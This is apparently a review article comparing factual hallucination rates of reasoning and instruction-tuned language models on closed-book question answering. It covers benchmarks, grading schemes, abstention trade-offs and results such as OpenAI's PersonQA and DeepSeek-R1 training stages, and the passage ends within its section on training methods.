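# Factual hallucination in reasoning models and instruction-tuned models on open-domain question answering

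## What is being compared, and how is a factual hallucination counted?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece. During training, it stores a great deal of factual knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that make up the network. It can often say correctly where an artist was born without using documents or a search engine, but it sometimes gives the wrong city in the same confident tone. A factual hallucination is a false answer given as fact, so "I don't know" does not count as one.

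Since 2024, developers have released models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These large reasoning models (LRMs) do much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, where intermediate steps lead to the result, but no such steps lead to a fact like an artist's birthplace. Researchers disagree about whether long thinking makes a model state more or fewer false facts when it answers from memory, partly because they differ in what they compare and what they count.

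### Instruction-tuned, reasoning and hybrid models

A base model, the product of the first and largest stage of training, only continues whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and answer directly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early example, InstructGPT. To make it, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people, then applied reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs that score well. The scores came from human preferences between pairs of outputs.

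Large reasoning models (LRMs) go through a further stage of training that teaches them to produce long chains of thought. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, trace these models back to OpenAI's o1. An LRM outputs a reasoning trace and then a final answer. An instruction-tuned model will also write out some steps if the user tells it to think step by step, but it has had no large-scale training in doing so. Yao and colleagues treat such prompting as a forerunner of LRMs.

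Hybrid models can answer with or without a thinking trace, using one set of weights. The best-studied family is Alibaba's Qwen3. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage called Thinking Mode Fusion, in which the developers fine-tuned a reasoning model on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. In thinking mode, the model writes its trace between two tags and then answers. In non-thinking mode, the prompt template supplies the tags with nothing between them, so the thinking phase is already over when the model starts to write. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, stress that both modes use identical parameters and that the template, rather than the model, determines the mode.

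According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), only the flagship Qwen3 models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, acquired their two modes through the fusion stage. The smaller models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned both modes from the flagships. Comparing Qwen3 models of different sizes therefore also involves comparing training methods to some degree.

### Three routes to a reasoning model

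The Chinese company DeepSeek has released a model for each of the main routes. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts with **RL alone**, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each training question the model wrote 16 answers, and fixed rules scored them. One rule rewarded a correct final answer, which a program can check in mathematics or by running code against tests. Another rewarded putting the reasoning between the right tags. The algorithm then compared each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

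advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The reward rules covered mathematics, coding and logic, and did not reward recalling facts such as a birthday.

DeepSeek-R1 was trained with **supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning (RL)**. SFT trains a model to imitate example outputs. DeepSeek began with a "cold start", which was SFT on a few thousand long chains of thought in a readable, conversational style, and then ran RL. A second round of SFT used both reasoning and non-reasoning data, and a second round of RL added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Yao and colleagues call the cold start plus RL the de facto method for commercial flagship models.

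In **distillation**, a smaller model is trained without RL to imitate reasoning traces generated by a stronger one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its Qwen-based distilled models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. Distillation costs far less than RL, and it produced many of the small reasoning models that researchers can run on their own machines.

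### The benchmarks

The tests in this literature are closed-book: the model sees a question and nothing else. Six question sets recur.

| Benchmark | Size | Sample question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 95,956 | In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place? | Egypt |
| NQ-Open | 3,610 in the test set | What does the zip in zip code stand for? | Zone Improvement Plan |
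| HotpotQA | 112,779 | Which earlier band had the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before "Apple" appeared? (paraphrased) | Malfunkshun |
| PopQA | about 14,000 | In what city was Zijah Sokolović born? | Sarajevo |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | Michio Sugeno |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | What is the longitude of Lilongwe in decimal format? | 33.7738 (33.7586 to 33.8022 accepted) |

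Two of these sets began as reading tests. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and attached about six web or Wikipedia documents to each. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for a question that needs both. HotpotQA's official settings give a system either the two right paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, or the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles to search. Closed-book studies drop the documents, so they test recall rather than reading. To answer the HotpotQA question in the table, a model must recall both that Andrew Wood was the singer who died and that he had sung in Malfunkshun. HotpotQA also includes comparison questions, some with yes-or-no answers that a model has a fair chance of guessing.

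NQ-Open consists of questions people typed into Google. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, took Google's Natural Questions collection, kept the questions with answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), and discarded the accompanying articles. They point out that quiz writers, unlike people searching, already know the answer and leave hints in the question, a difference that still matters.

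Popular topics dominate collections like these. PopQA, introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), includes more questions about obscure ones. The paper samples facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object. It turns them into questions with one template for each of 16 relationships, and uses Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject is. Some relationships are easy to guess, since a person's name often suggests their nationality, for example, so a right answer on PopQA does not always mean that the model had stored the fact.

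By 2024, TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy for the strongest models, so Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One trainer wrote each question and its answer, and a second trainer answered it independently. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed and at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Because of this filter, a model's error rate on SimpleQA is a poor estimate of its error rate in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

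In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found further problems with SimpleQA, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates, rebalanced the topics, checked conflicting sources and kept 1,000 of the harder questions. They also tagged each question by type. Only 3.7% need reasoning, such as subtracting one date from another, and 7.3% need several steps. If thinking helps a model on the remaining questions, it does so without deriving the answer.

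### Deciding whether an answer is right

The traditional method is exact match, in which a program lowercases the answer, strips minor differences and looks for it in a list of reference answers. This worked when systems copied short phrases out of documents, but it fails on models that write in sentences and on aliases. Yao and colleagues give the example of a TriviaQA question about the country that the Malaysian town of Limbang splits in two. The reference answer is "Abode of Peace", an epithet of Brunei, so a model that answers "Brunei" gets no credit.

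Exact match can mark many correct answers wrong. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people re-mark answers to 301 NQ-Open questions. InstructGPT scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. With 64 solved examples in the prompt, it scored 33.9% and 75.8%. The examples raised the exact-match score by about 21 points but the human-judged score by only about four, because they mostly taught the model to answer in the expected format. Reasoning models and instruction-tuned models also phrase their answers differently, so string matching could easily make a difference in style look like a difference in knowledge. PopQA's original rule is too lenient because it accepts any response that contains a reference answer, so a long response that mentions several candidates can pass.

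Recent studies use a second language model as judge. Given the question, the reference answer and the response, it decides whether the response means the same thing as the reference. Wang and colleagues say the judge should not rely on its own knowledge of the subject, because that would add another source of hallucination. Early judges were unreliable on long answers. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, people rejected 86 InstructGPT answers, of which InstructGPT as judge accepted 30 and GPT-4 accepted nine. Newer judges are much more reliable on short questions. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA responses and disagreed with the judge on two. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) compared another 300 judgments with human ones and also found two disagreements.

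A judge that can only say right or wrong puts "I don't know" in the same bin as a false answer. SimpleQA's grading scheme has three labels. Wei and colleagues illustrate them with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup:

- **Correct**: the response contains the reference answer, Wout Weghorst, and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Incorrect**: the response contradicts the reference in any way. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a response that names both players. Hedging does not help: "I think van Dijk, but I am not sure" still counts as wrong.
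- **Not attempted**: the response does not give the full answer and does not contradict it. Examples are "I don't know" and advice to look it up.

Researchers have applied the scheme to other benchmarks, but studies draw the lines between labels differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses one grading prompt for both SimpleQA and NQ-Open. Under the original definitions, an incomplete answer without false claims is "not attempted". *Cortex* (2026) instead prompts the judge to mark incomplete answers as incorrect, which would raise the measured hallucination rate of an unchanged model. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a newer closed-book benchmark, adds a fourth label for answers that are close but at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 for 24.8. Haas and colleagues looked for responses that SimpleQA's judge graded inconsistently over ten attempts. Several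 were borderline between a wrong answer and no answer. In one, the reference answer was 7, but the model replied that the television series in question never states the number, which could be an abstention or a false claim about the series. Such cases alone can produce small differences in hallucination rate between two studies.

### Accuracy and hallucination can rise together

With three labels, every question ends up as correct, incorrect or unanswered. Accuracy is the share of *all* questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate, as Zhao and colleagues define it, is the share of all questions that it answers incorrectly. Abstentions make up the remainder. It follows that

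hallucination rate = share answered × error rate among those answered

A model can therefore hallucinate more because it has become worse at the questions it answers, or because it answers more of them.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, Model A answers 500, getting 300 right and 200 wrong, and declines the rest. Model B answers 900, getting 380 right and 520 wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
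|---|---|---|
| Share answered | 50% | 90% |
| Error rate among those answered | 40% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy | 30% | 38% |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 52% |

Model B is more accurate than Model A, but it also hallucinates more than twice as often. If B gave the same results as A on the 500 questions that A answered, its 400 extra attempts produced 80 right answers and 320 false ones. Reporting only accuracy would show an improvement of eight points but leave out the false answers.

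Real models differ in how often they decline to answer. In Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA results, GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 65%. GPT-4o had higher accuracy (38.2% against 28.9%) but also a much higher hallucination rate (60.8% against 36.1%). Both are instruction-tuned models, so reasoning doesn't explain the gap. Developers make different choices about when a model should decline, and those choices affect any comparison between their models.

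Combined scores can hide the difference again. SimpleQA's main score is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *C* correct answers and *T* attempts on *N* questions, it equals 2*C* / (*N* + *T*). Model A gets 600/1,500 and model B gets 760/1,900, which are both 40%. The formula also encourages guessing, because one more attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of success exceeds half the current F-score. At 40%, any guess with a better than one-in-five chance of being correct raises the expected score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest an alternative that subtracts a penalty *p* for each wrong answer. With that scoring, A ranks above B once *p* exceeds a quarter of the credit for a correct answer. The right penalty depends on how the model will be used, so no benchmark can determine it.

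In many studies of reasoning models, including those by Yao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, the judge decides only whether an answer is correct. These studies therefore measure accuracy, which may fall because a model hallucinates more or because it abstains more.

### Three different comparisons

"Do reasoning models hallucinate more?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

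Researchers can give the same questions to a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned model, both as released by their developers. The results show users which model states fewer falsehoods, but they don't do much to explain why, because the models may also differ in size, training data and how readily they decline to answer.

**The same model before and after reasoning training.** Both models acquired the same knowledge in the first stage of training, so any difference between them must come from what happened afterwards. The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) objects that such pairs do not isolate reasoning, since data, rewards and optimization all change together. The "before" model is also often a substitute for the true starting point. Yao and colleagues wanted the exact starting point of each LRM but could not always use it. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with the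 instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 because running V3's base model would have cost too much. For several other LRMs, they used a base model with no instruction tuning and put three worked examples in its prompt. For Qwen3-32B, they used the same weights with thinking switched off, which is a different kind of comparison.

Turning thinking on and off in a hybrid model, with the same weights, is the cleanest test of what the reasoning trace itself does. Because both modes answer the same questions, researchers can also compare the answers to each one. An answer is recovered if it is wrong without thinking and right with it, and overturned if the reverse is true. Accuracy changes by the recovered share minus the overturned share, so a small net gain can hide many changes in both directions. The test cannot show the effect of reasoning training, since both modes have been through it, and the non-thinking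 mode is not the same as the instruction-tuned model that the developer might have built instead. The test also does not show what happens when a model that is already thinking thinks for longer, a distinction that Zhao and colleagues draw explicitly.

Suppose an instruction-tuned model answers 60% of a test correctly. Its developer gives it reasoning training, and the resulting hybrid scores 55% with thinking off and 62% with thinking on. Turning thinking on raises the hybrid's score by seven points without changing its weights. Compared with the original model, the hybrid scores two points higher with thinking on and five points lower with thinking off. Three researchers could each publish one of these differences, and readers would need to know which models and settings were compared to see that the results do not conflict.

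## Do released reasoning models make more factual errors than instruction-tuned ones?

The claim that reasoning models hallucinate more reached the press in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) released o3 and the smaller o4-mini with a system card, a document in which a developer describes its safety tests of a new model. One test was PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions and o4-mini to 48%, against 16% for o1, the company's earlier reasoning model. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* credits TechCrunch with the first report. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that the result deserved the dozens of similar headlines that followed. Willison (2025) also noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA. Without those details, outsiders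 cannot check its questions or grading.

### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI also tested the three models on SimpleQA, where the results for o1 and o3 were much closer. The first two columns of figures below are OpenAI's, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
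| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

OpenAI does not state the denominator for its percentages, but they appear to be shares of all questions, including those left unanswered, because o1's right and wrong answers on PersonQA add up to only 63%.

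OpenAI's explanation for o3's additional errors was that the model "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones. It said the cause needed more research. The PersonQA figures fit this description. o3 answered 92% of the questions, 29 percentage points more than o1, with right answers up 12 points and wrong answers up 17. If o3 had answered that many questions with o1's error rate, it would have been wrong on about 23% of all questions rather than 33%. So roughly seven points of the increase in wrong answers come from answering more often, and ten from being wrong more often when it answers. Those ten points don't prove that o3 knows less, because the questions o1 declined were probably harder than the ones it answered.

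If a right answer scores one point, o1 outscores o3 on PersonQA when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.7 points. At any penalty, o4-mini scores below o1, because it gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones on both tests. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, reasoning that smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more.

These results don't compare reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones, because OpenAI trained all three models with large-scale RL on chains of thought. The closest available comparison is with GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model. Wei and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had tested it on SimpleQA the year before, and it answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. o1 and o3 both gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o, while o4-mini gave more. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI ran the tests months apart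 and has not published the models' sizes. Still, the results for o1 and o3 point in the opposite direction from the headlines.

DeepSeek had published a more direct comparison in its January 2025 R1 paper, which reported that R1 answered 30.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly and the instruction-tuned V3 answered 24.9%. Both models have 671 billion parameters and were trained from the same base model, so neither size nor pretraining explains the gap. However, DeepSeek reported only the share of correct answers, so R1 could have made more false statements than V3 if it declined to answer less often, as o3 did compared with o1.

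### Two well-known results about other kinds of error

People often cite two other comparisons as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. The reasoning models did worse in both, but neither comparison tested short answers from memory.

*DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* comes from Vectara, a company that sells tools for building systems that answer from retrieved documents. Vectara's staff had both models summarize a set of articles, then checked whether each article supported its summary. The test counts a true fact added from the model's memory as a hallucination, but not an error repeated from the article. A model could therefore do badly on this test and still recall facts well.

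The size of Vectara's result also depends heavily on the judge. Its own detector, HHEM 2.1, gave R1 a hallucination rate of 14.3% and V3 3.9%. Vectara then used a method from Google that averages the verdicts of general-purpose language models, and tried three pairs of judges:

| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
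| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |

R1 hallucinated more than V3 by every measure Vectara used, but the ratio fell from nearly four with HHEM, Vectara's own detector, to about one and a half with pairs of judges. o1 hallucinated more than GPT-4o according to HHEM, but less according to all three pairs of judges. R1's typical summary was about as faithful as V3's, with median HHEM scores of 0.91 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is fully consistent. R1's scores varied much more, and Vectara suspects that R1 wrote many borderline summaries that were narrowly classed as hallucinations. Vectara thought it was too early to conclude that reasoning makes models less faithful. Vectara is also a vendor that scored the test partly with its own product, HHEM, which produced the headline figure of 14.3%.

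Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cite Vectara's leaderboard as a reason to suspect that reasoning models hallucinate more, but their own experiment tests a different task, writing long answers such as biographies. They ran two pairs of models on six sets of open-ended prompts. VeriScore, an automatic tool, broke each response into claims, searched Google for evidence on each claim and checked whether the evidence supported it. Factual precision is the share of claims that are supported, and the level of detail is the number of supported claims in a response.

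| Model | Type | Factual precision | Supported claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruction-tuned | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | instruction-tuned | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 44.7% | 27.0 |

Both reasoning models had lower precision than their counterparts on all six sets. QwQ-32B partly resembles o3, in that it made more supported claims as well as many more unsupported ones. R1 differs from o3 because it made fewer supported claims than V3. GPT-4o, judging overall helpfulness, still preferred QwQ's responses to its counterpart's 68% of the time and R1's to V3's 55% of the time. A reader judging general quality might not have noticed the extra false claims.

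This is stronger evidence than Vectara's because it tests what models state about the world, and the gaps are large and consistent. In a biography, however, the model chooses how many dates, places and prizes to mention, and each one is another chance to be wrong. A SimpleQA question asks for one fact, so the model chooses only whether to answer. A reasoning model could therefore do better than its counterpart on SimpleQA and worse on biographies, as R1 did. Chen and colleagues also did not have people check VeriScore's verdicts, citing cost, and a claim without support in search results is not always false.

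They suspect the cause is RL that rewards mathematics and coding but neglects factuality. In the same paper, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think before answering, with rewards for factual precision and relevance, and its precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. So a long answer written after long thinking can be more accurate than one written without it.

### Where released models stand in late 2026

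The most informative public figures now come from *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis's closed-book benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model loses no points for declining to answer. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The real improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores, since the revision dropped questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores.

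Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", but it divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, rather than by all questions. Its rate therefore measures how often a model makes something up when it doesn't give the right answer. The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. On PersonQA, o4-mini gave false answers to 48% of the questions and o3 to 33%. By Artificial Analysis' formula, o3 would look worse, with 33 wrong out of 41 not correct (80%) against 48 out of 64 (75%) for o4-mini.

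In the published scores, Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score (correct minus wrong) of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% and gave no full answer to the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on just under 5%, and gave no full answer to about 37%. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but gave between four and five times as many wrong answers. Both models reason before answering, so reasoning cannot account for the difference.

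The model with the lowest hallucination rate is also not necessarily the most useful. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the original version of *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B in its non-reasoning form. With only a billion parameters, that model has little knowledge to draw on, but when it failed to answer a question correctly, it nearly always declined or gave only a partial answer. Reasoning models can also top the ranking. In April, the lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' list had belonged to two versions of Grok 4.20 in reasoning mode, at 17% and 22%.

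Developers also shift between making models more cautious and having them attempt more questions from one release to the next. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate and the leads of OpenAI and xAI to higher accuracy. By June 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the same trade-off that OpenAI described for o3. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had about the same net score.

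Developers' figures are hard to compare with independent ones. Anthropic reports a net score of 57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, while Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1, which has identical weights, 43 on the full set that September. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions in the revised version differed by 0.2 points on average, so the public questions are not noticeably easier. The remaining explanation is differences in setup, since Fable has extra safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic sorts answers into three grades rather than four.

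OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released in September, has the same weakness as PersonQA because it also relies on an internal hallucination benchmark. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. On AA-Omniscience, whose method is public, GPT-6 Astra scored 44, one point above Fable 5.1 at the time.

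Other closed-book tests provide less evidence. Hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of an earlier Anthropic card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, but not how many of the rest it got wrong or declined to answer. Google's FACTS benchmark publishes how often models hedge. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that the benchmark's recall test treats Wikipedia as the truth and that Google's own model ranks first.

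The most useful evidence would be scores for the same model with thinking on and off, but that comparison is becoming impossible for the strongest models. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, describes the model's thinking as always on. The leaderboards show some models at different effort settings, which control how much they think. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of AA-Omniscience v1.1 correctly at its highest setting and 67% one step below. GPT-5.5 scored 57% and 56% in April. GPT-6 Astra's net score was a point lower at the higher of its two listed settings. So near the top of the effort range, extra thinking barely changes how much these models get right from memory. Going from no thinking to some thinking could have a quite different effect.

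### Size, training data and willingness to answer

Public evidence does not show that released reasoning models generally state more falsehoods than instruction-tuned ones. On SimpleQA, o1 and o3 did better than GPT-4o, and o4-mini did worse. As of late 2026, the differences among reasoning models are larger than any average difference between the two kinds. Released models also differ in three other ways that make it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning itself.

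According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy on its benchmark rises strongly with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate does not. A large reasoning model will therefore tend to be more accurate than a small instruction-tuned one, regardless of how reasoning affects accuracy. When Grok 4 led on accuracy in November 2025, Artificial Analysis suggested that its size might be the reason. Elon Musk has said the model has 3 trillion parameters.

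Training data is harder to account for, since developers publish little about it. Most reasoning models are newer than the instruction-tuned models people compare them with, so they were usually trained on later and often larger collections of text. SimpleQA has also been public since 2024, so the training data of newer models may include some of its questions. Artificial Analysis keeps 90% of its own questions private to guard against this.

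Two models with the same knowledge could still differ in how willing they are to answer, and published totals are not enough to correct for this. If o3 had answered only as many PersonQA questions as o1 did, it would have withheld its answers to 29% of the questions. Its hallucination rate would then have been between 4%, if all the withheld answers were wrong, and 33%, if all were right. o1's rate was 16%, so OpenAI's figures are compatible with o3 being either more or less reliable than o1 at the same level of caution. To find out which, researchers would need the answers to individual questions and a measure of the model's confidence in each.

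R1 and V3 are the same size and were trained on mostly the same data, so outside researchers have compared them on other closed-book questions.

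## Does the training method explain the difference?

In May 2025, Yao and colleagues compared twelve pairs of models, including R1 and V3, to test whether the way a reasoning model is trained determines how its factual accuracy changes. They concluded that SFT followed by RL raises accuracy, while RL alone or distillation alone lowers it. Their results largely fit that pattern, but the three groups of models also differ in baseline, training data and size, and DeepSeek's own results for R1 contradict part of the explanation.

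### Twelve pairs of models

Each model answered all the SimpleQA questions and 17,944 TriviaQA questions from memory. Qwen3-32B, with thinking on, graded the answers using SimpleQA's three labels, but Yao and colleagues report only the share of correct answers. Chat models received the same three solved questions as the base models, but in the user's message.

| Training route | Baseline | Reasoning model | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
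|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 (instruction-tuned) | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-9B (instruction-tuned) | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-32B (base) | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| RL alone | MiMo-7B (base) | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
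| RL alone | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| RL alone | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-14B (base) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Distillation | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
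| Distillation | Llama-3.3-70B (base) | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Distillation | Qwen3-14B (base) | Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models trained with SFT and then RL improved on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The three RL-only models lost between 5.6 and 29.9 points on TriviaQA, and two of them also lost points on SimpleQA. With this many questions, a difference of less than about one point could be due to chance. The SimpleQA gains of Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-Z1-32B and DeepMath-Zero are that small, but none of the TriviaQA changes are.

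The evidence against distillation is weaker. All five distilled models lost accuracy when their SimpleQA and TriviaQA scores were averaged. The losses ranged from 0.4 to 9.6 points, and the smallest model lost the most. But two of the models improved on TriviaQA, and a simple average gives one SimpleQA question as much weight as four TriviaQA questions. If the questions are pooled instead, Qwen3-14B gains almost a point and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model shows no net change.

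### What else separates the groups

All eight RL-only and distilled models were compared with a base model that had three examples in its prompt, but only one of the four models trained with SFT and then RL was. If the examples raise the base model's score, the choice of baseline could explain part of the pattern.

The choice of baseline seems to explain some of the RL-only losses but not all of them. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measured 49.4% on TriviaQA for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, about five points below the base model's score in Yao and colleagues' test. Against the instruction-tuned version, DeepMath-Zero would have lost 15 points rather than 20. For Llama-3.1-8B, the base and instruction-tuned versions score almost the same. This comparison is rough because the studies used different judges and different selections of questions. GLM-4-Z1-32B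 also improved on a base model, which the choice of baseline cannot explain.

The worked examples may also have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that examples in the prompt consistently make R1 perform worse. R1 still beat V3 by nearly five points on SimpleQA in Yao and colleagues' test, close to the gap DeepSeek reported.

The training data differed as well. R1's second round of SFT used roughly 805,000 examples, of which about 178,000 were general ones, including factual questions and answers. DeepSeek took some of these general examples from V3's own training data. R1's last RL stage also included factual questions. DeepMath-Zero comes from a project that built a large set of mathematics problems for RL, so its reasoning training probably didn't include factual questions. Training on factual questions isn't enough to prevent a loss of accuracy, though, because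 DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about the same 800,000 examples and they lost accuracy.

Some of the lost accuracy may not be due to hallucination. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated one invented quotation in its trace and never gave an answer. A user would have seen a broken response rather than a false answer given as fact. Yao and colleagues found such repetition in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong TriviaQA responses, or about 10% of all questions. If the model would otherwise have answered all of those correctly, repetition would account for half of its 20-point loss. A similar failure to produce answers seems likely in MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, because its accuracy fell so steeply, from 45.4% to 15.5%.

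Accuracy figures like Yao and colleagues' also don't show changes in how often a model guesses, which can be large. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tests the SFT stage alone of four methods meant to make models more truthful. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the starting model got 3.4% right, declined 81.2% and so got 15.4% wrong. After SFT with FAITH, one of the four methods, it got 4.6% right, declined 0.1% and got 95.3% wrong. With FLAME, another of the methods, it got 2.9% right and 11.1% wrong. These methods do not aim to produce reasoning models, but the results show how much the choice of SFT examples can change how often a model guesses.

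### Results from within one training run

DeepSeek tested R1 at several stages of its development. All the versions descend from the same base model, so size and pretraining are constant.

| Version | Most recent training | SimpleQA accuracy | Chinese SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL alone | 30.3% | 66.4% |
| R1-Dev1 | cold-start SFT | 17.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Dev2 | first RL stage | 28.2% | 64.2% |
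| R1-Dev3 | second round of SFT | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| R1 | second RL stage | 30.1% | 63.7% |

R1-Zero, which was trained only with RL, did as well on SimpleQA as the finished R1 and 5.4 points better than V3. This is strong evidence against the claim that RL without a cold start necessarily lowers factual accuracy. R1-Zero is about 20 times the size of the largest RL-only model in Yao and colleagues' study, so the claim could still hold for smaller models.

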